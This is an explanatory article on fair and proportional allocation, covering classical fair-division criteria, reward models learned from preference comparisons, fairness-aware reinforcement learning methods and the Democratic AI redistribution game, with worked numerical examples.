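# Teaching AI systems fair and proportional allocation in shared tasks

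## Fair division, proportional shares and learned rewards

Fair allocation is the problem of dividing goods, work or money among several people in a way that they, or others judging on their behalf, can accept as fair. Philosophers have discussed it since antiquity, and in the 1940s the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus and his colleagues in Poland gave it a formal theory. AI researchers have recently added another approach, in which a program infers the rule from people's comparisons, votes and judgements instead of being given it. They have tried this on simulated agents, language models, economic games, robots working in teams and the allocation of donated kidneys. In each case an allocator, which may be a person, program or robot, decides who gets what, and the first difficulty is defining what a fair allocator would do.

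### Four ways to divide the same money

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, make apple juice together and sell it for 120 euros. Ana's trees gave twelve crates of apples this year, and she brings six. Ben's trees gave two, and he brings both. Ana has a household of five to feed, while Ben lives alone.

Equal division gives everyone the same amount, so Ana and Ben get 60 euros each. Contribution-proportional division pays people in proportion to what they put in. Ana brought six crates and Ben brought two, so she gets 90 and he gets 30. Effort-relative division pays people in proportion to the fraction of their possible contribution that they made. Ana brought half her crop and Ben all of his, so she gets 40 and he gets 80. Division by need, measured by household size, gives her 100 and him 20. Ana's share ranges from a third of the money to five sixths depending on the rule, even though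 the facts and arithmetic are correct in each case.

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues wrote the first three of these principles as formulas for an experiment with pairs of students. Each student chose an amount q to invest, and chance set a rate of return a, so the student produced a·q. Call the pair's joint income X. Equal division gives each student X/2. Contribution-proportional division, which the economists call libertarian, gives the first student a₁·q₁, the amount that student produced. Effort-relative division, their liberal egalitarian ideal, gives the first student the fraction q₁/(q₁ + q₂) of X, on the view that people are responsible for their choices but not for their luck. All the students started with the same 300 kroner, so the amount invested could stand for effort. When people start with unequal means, as Ana and Ben do, each person's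 contribution has to be divided by what they had available. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) use that version in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*.

The three formulas often agree, but an observed choice is evidence for one principle over another only when the two give different answers. If both students invest the same sum at the same rate, all three formulas give each student half. If both invest 100 but one doubles the money and the other quadruples it, they produce 200 and 400. Contribution-proportional division gives them those amounts, while the other two formulas give each student 300. If one student invests 200 and doubles it while the other invests 100 and quadruples it, each produces 400. Equal and contribution-proportional division then both give each student 400, while effort-relative division gives 533 to the larger investor and 267 to the other.

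Dividing by need requires different information. Gilgen and Zangger (2025), in *From principles to practice*, asked respondents in a Swiss survey to divide a fixed 18,000 francs in pay among three hypothetical hospital employees. The descriptions indicated need through children, health and the presence of a partner, and merit through occupation and commitment to the job. Need can also be defined as a threshold, as in the laboratory experiment of Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, where the experimenters set the amount each participant required. If Ana needed 70 euros and Ben 20, the need principle would account for 90 of the 120 euros but would not determine how to divide the remaining 30. Even equality has variants. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* includes an unbiased lottery among them, which is sensible when there is a single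 indivisible good.

### Two meanings of "proportional"

In psychology and in ordinary speech, a proportional division matches reward to contribution. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* traces the idea to Aristotle, whose formula makes the ratio of outcome to input the same for both people. Ana's 90 euros for six crates and Ben's 30 for two both come to 15 euros a crate. But the formula doesn't specify what counts as an input. If the input is the fraction of the crop instead of the number of crates, 40 euros for one half matches 80 euros for the whole. Contribution-proportional and effort-relative division are therefore the same equation with different denominators, and much of the argument between their supporters is about which denominator to use.

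"Proportional" has a different meaning in fair-division theory, the branch of mathematics and economics that Steinhaus founded. There, a proportional share is a bundle that the recipient values at 1/n or more of the total, where n is the number of people. In the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022) apply this condition to every person, regardless of contribution. Ben's proportional share of the juice money is 60 euros, twice what he would get if he were paid in proportion to his contribution.

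This condition is easy to meet with money, since an equal split always satisfies it. It is harder to meet with indivisible goods that people value differently. Suppose Ana and Ben give up the juice business and divide their press, barrel and cart. Ana values these at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. The numbers come from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025). Values are additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts, so all three items together are worth 100 to each person, and the proportional share is 50.

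No allocation gives both of them 50. With three goods and two people, someone receives at most one good, and no single good is worth 50 to either of them. Ana values the press most, at 45, and Ben values the barrel most, at 40. The table lists the six ways to hand out all the goods so that each person gets at least one. The last two columns refer to weaker conditions, which the next paragraphs define.

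| Ana gets | Ben gets | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | Sum | Product | EF1 | Both have maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | barrel, cart | 45 | 65 | 110 | 2,925 | yes | yes |
| barrel | press, cart | 20 | 60 | 80 | 1,200 | no | no |
| cart | press, barrel | 35 | 75 | 110 | 2,625 | yes | no |
| press, barrel | cart | 65 | 25 | 90 | 1,625 | no | no |
| press, cart | barrel | 80 | 40 | 120 | 3,200 | yes | yes |
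| barrel, cart | press | 55 | 35 | 90 | 1,925 | yes | no |

The other classical condition is envy-freeness, which means that nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. When two people with additive values share out everything, envy-freeness is equivalent to proportionality, because anyone who values their own bundle at less than half the total must value the other bundle at more than half. Among three or more people, envy-freeness is the stricter condition. Here it fails in all six rows, but it can be restored by leaving an item unallocated. Suppose Ana takes the press, Ben takes the barrel and nobody takes the cart. Ana values the press at 45 and the barrel at 20, while Ben values the barrel at 40 and the press at 35. Hosseini and Khanna list this as an envy-free outcome of their example, although it wastes the cart.

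Theorists have relaxed the conditions rather than waste goods. An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if any envy disappears once the envious person ignores some single good in the other's bundle. If Ana has the press and Ben has the rest, she values his bundle at 55 and her own at 45, but the allocation is EF1 because she would not envy him if she ignored either the barrel or the cart. If she has only the barrel, she values his bundle at 80 and her own at 20, and the allocation is not EF1 because his bundle would still be worth 35 to her without the press.

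EF1 allocations always exist, and people can reach one by taking turns, as children do, each picking the good they like best among those left. Someone who picks earlier never envies someone who picks later, because they choose first in every round. The later picker may envy the earlier one, but not if she disregards his first pick, because she then chooses before him in every round that follows. If Ana starts, she takes the press, Ben the barrel and Ana the cart. If Ben starts, he takes the barrel, Ana the press and Ben the cart. EF1 permits both outcomes, and who starts determines which one they reach.

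A stricter version, EFX, requires the envy to disappear no matter which good is ignored, even the least valuable. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) showed that such allocations do not always exist if values can be non-additive, giving a counterexample with three people and eight goods. Whether they always exist for additive values and more than three people remains open.

The maximin share, a relaxation of proportionality, is the most a person could secure by dividing the goods into n bundles and keeping the worst one. Ana would split the goods into the press (45) and the other two (55), so her maximin share is 45. Ben would split them into the barrel (40) and the rest (60), so his is 40. The maximin share never exceeds the proportional share, as *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations* (2025) notes, because the worst of n bundles cannot be worth more than 1/n of the total. Two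 people can always get their maximin shares if one divides the goods into two bundles and the other chooses. With three or more people, *On MMS allocations with few items* (2026) reports, sometimes no allocation gives everyone their maximin share, even with additive values. But some allocation always gives everyone a constant fraction of it, and the best fraction proved so far is a little over three quarters. No constant fraction of the proportional share can be guaranteed, because if two people both want a single good, one of them gets nothing.

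Only two allocations in the table satisfy both relaxed conditions. Either Ana gets the press and Ben the rest, or Ben gets the barrel and Ana the rest. Choosing between them takes a further criterion, and the usual criteria give different answers. Equitability, which means that everyone is as close as possible to equally happy with their bundle, favours the first allocation, with values of 45 and 65, over the second, with 80 and 40. The first is also better for the worse-off person. Utilitarian welfare, the sum of the values, favours the second by 120 to 110. Nash welfare, their product, also favours the second, by 3,200 to 2,925.

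Both of these are welfare functions, formulas that turn the outcomes of several people into one number. An allocation that maximises the product, or Nash welfare, is always EF1, and no other allocation makes one person better off without making someone else worse off; Amanatidis and colleagues give the proof. Changing one person's units also doesn't change which allocation maximises the product. Suppose Ben states his values in cents while Ana uses euros, so that his become 3,500, 4,000 and 2,500. The sum is now largest when Ben gets everything, and the gap in happiness is smallest when Ana does. The same allocation still maximises the product, and the sets of EF1 and maximin-share allocations do not change either. The sum and the gap depend on comparing one person's numbers with another's, which many philosophers and economists doubt one can do.

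None of these criteria depends on who bought the press, who did the work or who has five people to feed. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that need and merit fall outside the notions it tests. Fair-division theory in this form treats everyone's claim as equal and works from their preferences, while the four principles in the juice example concern whose claim is larger. An allocator in a real shared task usually has to consider both people's preferences and the size of their claims.

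### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Preference learning means inferring what people value from their choices between options. Developers show people two outcomes, record which they prefer, and fit a function, called the reward model, that gives every outcome a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the method as applied to large language models, where people compare two answers to the same prompt. The mathematics is the same if they compare two ways of dividing a press, a barrel and a cart.

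The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two allocations get equal scores when people choose each equally often. If 75% of people choose A, the odds are three to one and A's score is higher by ln 3, about 1.1. Only the difference is meaningful, because scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the choices exactly as well as 101.1 and 100. The scores therefore rank allocations relative to one another without setting a threshold for fairness.

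A program fits the model by adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If it learned a separate score for each allocation, it would have no score for an allocation nobody had compared, so the model computes scores from features instead. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of two features, the value that the worse-off person receives and the sum of both values, and the program has to learn the weights. Suppose also that 75% of observers prefer the allocation worth 45 and 65 to the one worth 80 and 40. The first allocation gives the worse-off person 5 more but has a sum 10 lower, so 5 times the first weight minus 10 times the second must equal ln 3, about 1.1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, so the program needs another comparison. If 95% of observers prefer the same allocation to the one worth 55 and 35, then 10 times the first weight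 plus 20 times the second must equal ln 19, about 2.9. The two equations together give weights of about 0.257 and 0.019, so the weight on the worse-off person's value is nearly fourteen times the weight on the sum. With these weights, the model predicts that about 93% of observers would prefer the allocation worth 45 and 65 to one worth 35 and 75, although no observer compared those two.

To turn a trained language model into a reward model, developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The features are then the thousands of quantities the network computes internally, instead of ones picked by hand. This makes the reward model far more flexible but far harder to interpret.

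Reinforcement learning then puts the scores to use. The system that acts, called the policy, tries out responses or allocations, receives a score for each from the reward model, and shifts towards those that score well. Since the reward model is only an approximation, a policy that pursues the score without restraint may end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the system as it was before this stage:

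average reward − τ × (distance from the reference policy)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Its value affects fairness. Suppose the scores of two allocations differ by ln 3 and the reference policy chooses each half of the time. If τ is 1, the policy that maximises the objective chooses the higher-scoring allocation 75% of the time, just as the observers did. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises the odds to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, so the quarter of observers who preferred the other allocation have almost no influence on what the system does.

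The formula also does not distinguish a group in which everyone wavers from one in which three out of four people are certain and the fourth is equally certain of the opposite. Preference data are not ground truth, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and two reasonable annotators may disagree. Such disagreement is normal in questions of distribution. Cappelen and colleagues found adherents of all three ideals among the students they studied.

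AI research also commonly uses the word "fairness" in two other senses, which concern different problems. *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) observes that much of the machine-learning literature uses it to mean the absence of discrimination by race, gender or another group attribute. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that a reward model's scores should be spread evenly across types of text, such as long and short answers.

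### Why learn the rule instead of writing it

The simplest reason is that nobody has the right rule to write. Hosseini and Khanna point out that no fairness axiom is universally accepted, and the equipment example shows how quickly reasonable axioms diverge. Koster and colleagues also worry that the AI researchers writing the rule may hold biased views or differ from the wider population. If a system learns from people's votes, researchers don't have to choose the objective themselves.

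There is also a technical reason to use neural networks to learn allocation rules. Economists have long designed rules with proven properties, but *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists can do this only for fairly simple problems. The auction that earns the seller the most is known for one item, but only partly known for two bidders and two items. The proofs also tend to assume that participants are rational, and people who share a pot of money do not reliably behave that way. A neural network can search a much larger space of rules and train on how people actually respond.

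The first argument is weaker than it looks, because somebody still decides whom to ask, how to combine their answers and which features the model receives. A simple majority can override a minority with a legitimate complaint, as both Koster and colleagues and Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge. In the fitted example, the features were the worse-off person's value and the sum. If Ana had paid for all three pieces of equipment, the scores would have been the same, and no number of further comparisons could have taught the model to take her payment into account.

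Using a learned reward mainly means giving up a guarantee of fairness. An algorithm that maximises Nash welfare produces an EF1 allocation on every instance, so Cookson and colleagues use it as the yardstick for language models, which come with no such proof. The two learned weights above strongly favour the worse-off person, but if Ben states his values in cents, the allocation that gives him everything and Ana nothing scores highest. The fitting did not prevent this because none of the comparisons included such a case. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models of human behaviour can perform quite poorly outside the situations their training data came from.

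A written rule is also easy to inspect, while a large network seldom is. Han and colleagues contrast classical decision aids, which have explicit rules an auditor can check, with language models, which have no such rules. Limiting a system can make it somewhat easier to understand. Koster and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no memory, so they could describe its whole policy as a two-dimensional surface.

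Finally, a learned rule loses the guarantee that honesty is the best strategy. Economists can prove that in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to her. No comparable result exists for a learned rule, and people who know that their choices will train the allocator have a reason to choose strategically. If Ben understood how the scores worked, he would have good reason to switch to cents.

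## Learning a reward from comparisons that favour fair outcomes

A reward model normally gives an outcome a single score, which hides who gained and who lost. Fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning (FPbRL) instead estimates a separate reward for each person and combines the rewards with a welfare function. *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on simulated agents.

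The method builds on the usual way of fitting a reward model to tasks with many steps. A teacher picks the better of two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and the program scores each segment by adding up the estimated rewards for its steps. The total is the same whether one person gets ten units or two people get five each.

### A separate reward for each person

In FPbRL, a neural network outputs K numbers for every situation and action, one for each of K people. (Siddique and colleagues call them objectives, because the parties in their tests are animal species, minerals and roads.) Adding up each number over a segment, with later steps counting slightly less, gives K totals. The program sorts these from lowest to highest and combines them with the generalised Gini welfare function, which the economist John Weymark described in 1981:

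φ = w₁ × (lowest total) + w₂ × (second lowest) + … + w_K × (highest total)

The weights are positive and strictly decreasing, so the worst-off person counts most.

Suppose one segment gives Ana 8 and Ben 2, while another gives them 5 and 4. With a weight of 2/3 on the worse-off person and 1/3 on the other, the first segment scores 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 8 = 4, and the second scores 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 5 = 4.33. The second scores higher although its total is smaller, 9 against 10, and it does so whenever the weight on the worse-off person exceeds 0.6. For two people and these weights, the score equals half the total minus a sixth of the gap, so one more unit in total makes up for a gap three units wider. For example, a segment that gives them 7 and 3 also scores 4.33, because its total is one unit larger than that of 5 and 4 and its gap is three units wider.

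Siddique and colleagues chose this function because it has three properties they require of a fair rule. It is efficient, since giving anyone more raises the score. It is equitable because it satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, which counts a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as an improvement. For example, moving one unit from Ana to Ben changes the split from 8 and 2 to 7 and 3 and raises the score from 4 to 4.33. The function is also impartial because its weights depend on rank rather than identity, so 8 for Ana and 2 for Ben scores the same as the reverse. Like the fair-division criteria, it therefore does not take into account who did the work.

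The Gini function needs to sort the amounts people receive before weighting them, because giving each person a fixed weight can rule out an even outcome. Suppose the only possible outcomes for Ana and Ben are 10 and 0, 4 and 4, or 0 and 10. If each person has a fixed weight and the two weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided outcomes always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects 4 and 4. The Gini function gives 4 to the even outcome and 3.33 to the others. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that fixed weighted sums cannot express goals such as Nash welfare or raising the minimum.

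### From comparisons to a policy

The program next puts the welfare scores into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of total rewards. For scores of 4.33 and 4, the formula predicts that a teacher will pick the more even segment 58% of the time. With the totals of 9 and 10 instead, it would predict that the teacher picks the lopsided segment 73% of the time. The fitting works as before.

Because the welfare function is impartial, the program cannot learn from the comparisons which reward belongs to which person. If the network swapped its first and second outputs everywhere, every welfare score and every prediction would stay the same. The swap would not harm a policy that maximises the same impartial function, but because it is possible, the fitted numbers cannot be used to measure how well Ana or Ben is doing.

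Siddique and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The program estimates each person's expected return under the current policy and ranks people by it. It then works out which policy change would raise each person's return and adds these changes together, giving the most weight to the one that helps the person with the lowest expected return. If Ben overtakes Ana, their weights swap. The updated policy produces new segments, the teacher compares them, and the program refits the rewards before the next round.

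Comparisons apply the welfare function to single segments, while the policy update applies it to average returns over many runs. If a policy gives two people 10 and 0 half the time and 0 and 10 the other half, each averages 5, so the policy scores 5 and beats one that always gives 4 and 4. Yet a teacher who applies the function to single segments would choose 4 and 4 over either lopsided result. Fairness on average may satisfy neighbours who take turns with a cart every week, but it is less suitable when the division happens only once.

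### Otters, minerals and traffic

Siddique and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. In the first, an agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the northern abalone they eat. At each step it can introduce otters, act against poaching, control the otter population, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. Either species can die out if the agent manages them badly, and the two rewards are their population densities.

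The second is a five-by-five grid where an agent collects gold, gems and stones. Gold and gems are worth 1 each and stones 0.4, but the grid always has two stones and only one piece of gold and one gem. The third is a traffic light at an eight-lane junction, where the agent has to reduce waiting times on four sides. Each weight in the welfare function was half the one before it, which for two species gives the 2/3 and 1/3 used above.

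The baselines were ordinary PPO and standard preference-based learning with a single reward. Siddique and colleagues trained each system at least five times from different random starting points and evaluated the results over a hundred runs. FPbRL had the highest welfare score in all three simulations. It also had the lowest coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the parties' results divided by their mean. On the grid, the baselines accumulated some resources at the expense of others. At the junction, they favoured busy lanes, whereas FPbRL gave more priority to lanes with few cars. This prevented extremely long waits for any driver but slightly increased total waiting time.

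FPbRL's first place on welfare is unsurprising, because it was the only one of the three systems that optimized for welfare. Its lower variation is somewhat better evidence. A policy trained on the Gini function with the true rewards would have been a more demanding baseline, and Siddique and other colleagues had already shown how to build one in 2020. The difference between that policy and FPbRL would measure how much fairness FPbRL loses by inferring the rewards from comparisons.

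### A program made the comparisons

Siddique and colleagues compared these segments using synthetic preferences, because they are convenient to collect, and left human feedback to future work. Their simulated teacher ranks segments by welfare, they designed the learner on the assumption that it does, and they scored the finished policy by welfare too. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a known rule well enough to act on it, but not that a program has learned what people consider fair.

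People might well apply a different rule. Suppose observers know that Ana did four fifths of the work, and they consistently choose 8 for Ana and 2 for Ben over 5 and 4. Because the welfare weights are fixed in advance, the fitting can change only the estimated rewards, for instance by crediting Ben with more than he received in the first segment. The predictions might improve, but the estimate of Ben's income would be wrong, because the observers were judging what each person deserved.

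The journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), made the synthetic teachers less reliable. Some judged short-sightedly, some deviated from their own preferences and some gave perturbed answers. The method still found policies that balanced efficiency and equity. This makes it more credible as engineering, because real teachers make mistakes too. But these teachers applied the welfare function badly, which is a different problem from believing in another principle.

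Simulated teachers are the norm in this field, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Decomposition and Foresight*. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared synthetic labels with those of a crowd of people who judged simulated bodies learning to stand, walk and run, and found that the synthetic labels were a good proxy only under some circumstances. Observers can largely agree on what counts as walking, but people hold different principles about distribution, so one should expect a larger mismatch there.

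### Logarithms and the alpha-fair family

Proportional fairness is one of many alternatives to the Gini function. Engineers first used it to share out capacity in telecommunication networks, and it maximises the sum of the logarithms of what people get. "Proportional" refers to percentage gains and losses, not to rewarding people in proportion to their contributions. An allocation is proportionally fair if no alternative has percentage changes that add up to more than zero. If Ana has 8 units and Ben has 2, moving one unit to Ben means Ana loses 12.5% and Ben gains 50%, so the original allocation is not proportionally fair. If the ten units can be split freely, only 5 and 5 is. Maximising the sum of the logarithms selects the same allocation as maximising Nash welfare, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

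The alpha-fair family contains this rule as a special case. The score is the sum over people of

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x when α = 1

At α = 0 this is the plain total. As α grows, the worst-off person matters more, and in the limit only that person counts. An extra unit is worth x^(−α) to someone who already has x, so if Ana has 8 and Ben has 2, a unit counts 4^α times as much when it goes to Ben. That is twice as much at α = 0.5, four times at 1 and eight times at 1.5. The table applies several of these functions to the two earlier segments. Scores are comparable only within a row.

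| Welfare function | 5 and 4 | 8 and 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total (α = 0) | 9 | 10 | 8 and 2 |
| α = 0.5 | 8.47 | 8.49 | 8 and 2 |
| Sum of logarithms (α = 1) | 3.00 | 2.77 | 5 and 4 |
| α = 1.5 | −1.89 | −2.12 | 5 and 4 |
| Generalised Gini (2/3, 1/3) | 4.33 | 4 | 5 and 4 |
| Worst-off person only | 4 | 2 | 5 and 4 |

The verdict changes just above α = 0.5. The Gini function weights people only by rank, so a unit for the worse-off person counts twice as much as one for the better-off person whether they have 2 and 8 or 4.9 and 5. Alpha-fair functions respond to the size of the gap, but those with α of 1 or more have no finite value if someone has nothing.

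In FPbRL, someone has to choose a social welfare function before the fitting starts. Saha and Ziebart try to avoid this choice when learning from users with different preferences. They use a strict criterion called stochastic dominance to look for policies that guarantee an improvement for all users under any social welfare function.

### Writing the fair objective in directly

Designers who already know which welfare function they want and can observe the rewards do not need a teacher. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov Games*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) trained groups of agents directly on proportional fairness. They used CleanUp, a game in which seven agents earn rewards by picking apples. The apples grow only while a river is clean enough, and an agent cannot pick apples while it is cleaning the river.

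Agents trained on the sum of logarithms collected about 120 apples per episode in total, and each agent collected a similar amount. Agents trained on the total reward collected about 40. Two of them did all the harvesting, while the others cleaned or did nothing. Their Gini coefficient was near 0.8. This is a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything.

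The agents trained to maximise the total collected fewer apples overall than those trained on the fair objective. With perfect training this could not happen, so the difference must come from how the agents learn. Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples gets much the same reward whatever it does, and so learns little about its own actions. The fair objective divides each agent's signal by that agent's expected return, which reduces the influence of those already doing well. Giving others' results somewhat less weight than one's own helped further. Agents that weighted others at 0.7 collected the most apples, and those that weighted everyone equally did worst among the variants. Apples were not very scarce in these tests, and Xu and colleagues propose a harder version with more agents and slower regrowth.

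The group then extended the approach to the whole alpha-fair family. In *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) prove that an idealised version of their algorithm never lowers the fair objective from one update to the next, and that it approaches points where no agent could raise the objective by changing only its own behaviour. The proof requires positive, bounded rewards and agents that can see the full state of the game. They tested α values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on CleanUp and on a game in which apples stop regrowing if the agents pick too many. Higher values generally brought lower Gini coefficients. But training became unstable above 1, because the objective then depends almost entirely on the agents that learn worst. If those agents stop improving, every agent's updates become erratic. A designer who cares a great deal about the worst-off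 may therefore have to use a lower α than that concern calls for.

### Adding fairness when the policy runs

Retraining a policy for every new idea of fairness takes a lot of computation. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves a trained policy unchanged and adjusts its choices as it acts. Developers more often use this technique, called inference-time alignment, on language models.

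The adjustment has to take the past into account. Suppose one action gives a unit to Ana and another gives a unit to Ben. If they have 10 and 2 so far, the unit should go to Ben, and if they have 2 and 10 it should go to Ana, even though the situation is otherwise identical. Siddique and colleagues therefore train a second network, QFair, which takes the running totals as an input and estimates how much each action will eventually add to the Gini score. With the weights used above, the unit adds 2/3 if it goes to the worse-off person and 1/3 otherwise. QFair learns from recorded runs of the original policy with a little random exploration mixed in. The new probability of an action a is proportional to

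(original probability of a) × exp(λ × QFair score of a)

Here λ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the original policy takes one action 90% of the time and a fairer one 10% of the time, and the fairer action's λ-weighted score is higher by 1, its probability rises to about 23%. An action the original policy never takes still has a probability of zero after the adjustment.

QFair's stated goal is the welfare of average returns, but the increments it learns from add up to the welfare of a single run. For the policy that alternates between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10), the welfare of average returns is 5, while the welfare of a single run is 3.33. The method therefore penalises inequality within a run more than the stated goal requires.

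In the otter and abalone simulation, the adjusted policies were the most balanced of those tested and had the highest minimum populations. The results were much weaker in Harvest–Regrow, a grid with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat, which differ in value and in how fast they regrow. The table gives average results over five training runs for PPO and for A2C, another standard algorithm. The paper scales the coefficient of variation so that it is close to 1 when one crop supplies everything.

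| Policy | Total reward | Largest crop | Smallest crop | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700.3 | 700.2 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| PPO adjusted when run | 804.1 | 723.5 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| PPO trained on the Gini function | 483.1 | 203.5 | 52.1 | 0.28 |
| A2C trained on the Gini function | 613.5 | 613.3 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The adjustment increased the total and reduced the measured inequality, but the smallest crop still yielded practically nothing. The extra reward went mostly to the two crops in the middle, probably because the original policy almost never visited the neglected patch, which left the formula little to amplify and QFair few examples to learn from. In a four-room maze with three resources, the adjustment likewise raised PPO's smallest return only from 0.03 to 0.22, while PPO trained on the Gini function reached 57. But training on the Gini function doesn't guarantee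 a fair outcome either, since A2C was trained on it from the start in Harvest–Regrow and still collected almost nothing but a single crop.

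## A redistribution rule trained on players' votes

In the simulations above, researchers chose the welfare function and a program applied it. Koster and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, instead trained a neural network to divide a common fund among the players in whatever way won the most votes from them. They called the approach Democratic AI.

### The game and three ways to pay out the fund

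Four people play a game of ten rounds. In each round, every player receives an endowment of coins, privately decides how many to put into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6, and an allocator, which the players know as the referee, pays all of it back to them. One "head" player receives 10 coins a round. The three "tail" players all receive the same endowment, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each and doesn't change between rounds. The experimenters assign these roles at random, so nobody has earned the larger endowment.

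Suppose player i has endowment eᵢ and contributes cᵢ, and the four contributions add up to C. The fund is then 1.6·C, and the three principles pay player i as follows:

- equal division: 1.6·C / 4
- contribution-proportional division: 1.6·cᵢ
- effort-relative division: 1.6·C·ρᵢ / P

Here ρᵢ = cᵢ/eᵢ is the fraction of the endowment that the player gave, and P is the sum of the four fractions.

In an example round, the players have endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and contribute 5, 4, 4 and 4. The 17 coins grow to 27.2. The players contributed fractions of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 of their endowments, so P is 3.5 and effort-relative division gives the head player a seventh of the fund. The table shows the payouts, and its last three columns show the head player's final total, including any coins kept, after giving 0, 5 or 10 coins while the tail players still give everything.

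| Rule | Head's payout | Each tail's payout | Head ends with, giving 0 | Giving 5 | Giving 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.8 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| Contribution-proportional | 8.0 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Effort-relative | 3.9 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

Under equal division, each contributed coin returns only 0.4 coins to its contributor, so players do best by keeping their coins and taking a share of what others contribute. Contribution-proportional division returns 1.6 coins for each coin contributed, so players gain by contributing. Effort-relative division rewards the tail players for contributing, but in this round the head player does best by giving nothing. If all four players give everything, each receives 0.4 times the group's total endowment, which is at least the head player's original 10 coins only if the total is at least 25. Full contribution by everyone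 therefore leaves the head player with less than 10 coins when the tail players start with 2 or 4 coins each, and with more when they start with 6 or more.

People behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. In a first experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over the rounds under equal division and rose under contribution-proportional division. Under effort-relative division, tail players with 2 or 4 coins soon learned to give, while head players' contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less under this rule when the others were poorer. A rule that aims to win the tail players' votes therefore also has to keep the head player contributing, because otherwise there will be little to share.

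### Virtual players who vote

The network needed about ten million simulated games to learn its rule, far too many to play with real people. So Koster and colleagues recorded people playing under various rules and endowments, and trained virtual players on the recordings. Each virtual player is a neural network that predicts how many coins a person in that player's position would contribute next, based on everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts.

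The virtual players' votes came from a formula that the researchers wrote themselves after studying pilot data. Let R be a player's payouts over a whole game, each divided by that player's endowment. Then

P(vote for A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with 1.4·R as the score. A player whose R is higher by 1 under A votes for A about 80% of the time. To raise R by 1, a tail player with 4 coins a round needs 4 more coins over the game, while the head player needs 10. Moving a coin from the head player to an undecided tail player therefore gains more expected votes than it loses, so the training signal already favoured the poorer players.

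Some evidence supported the formula. In the preprint *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) analysed what predicted real votes against four rival rules. Payout relative to endowment was the only measure that helped predict votes in all four cases, although the absolute number of coins also mattered in two. After voting, players answered questions about the two referees. Their answers about which referee would leave them individually better off were by far the best predictor of their votes. Judgements of which was fairer also predicted votes, but much less strongly. Votes in this game therefore mostly reflect players' own earnings, so a rule trained on them is fair only to the extent that fairness earns voters more or matters to them apart from their earnings.

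The network also needed an opponent to beat. Koster and colleagues built a family of rules with two adjustable settings, v and w:

payout = v × (relative part) + (1 − v) × (absolute part)

The absolute part is based on coins contributed and the relative part on fractions of endowment. In each part, w is the weight on the player's own contribution and 1 − w is the weight on the average of the other three players' contributions. This family of rules includes contribution-proportional division (w = 1, v = 0), effort-relative division (w = 1, v = 1) and equal division (w = 1/4, any v). In a tournament among the virtual players, effort-relative division beat every other rule in the family, but it won only about 53% of the votes against contribution-proportional division.

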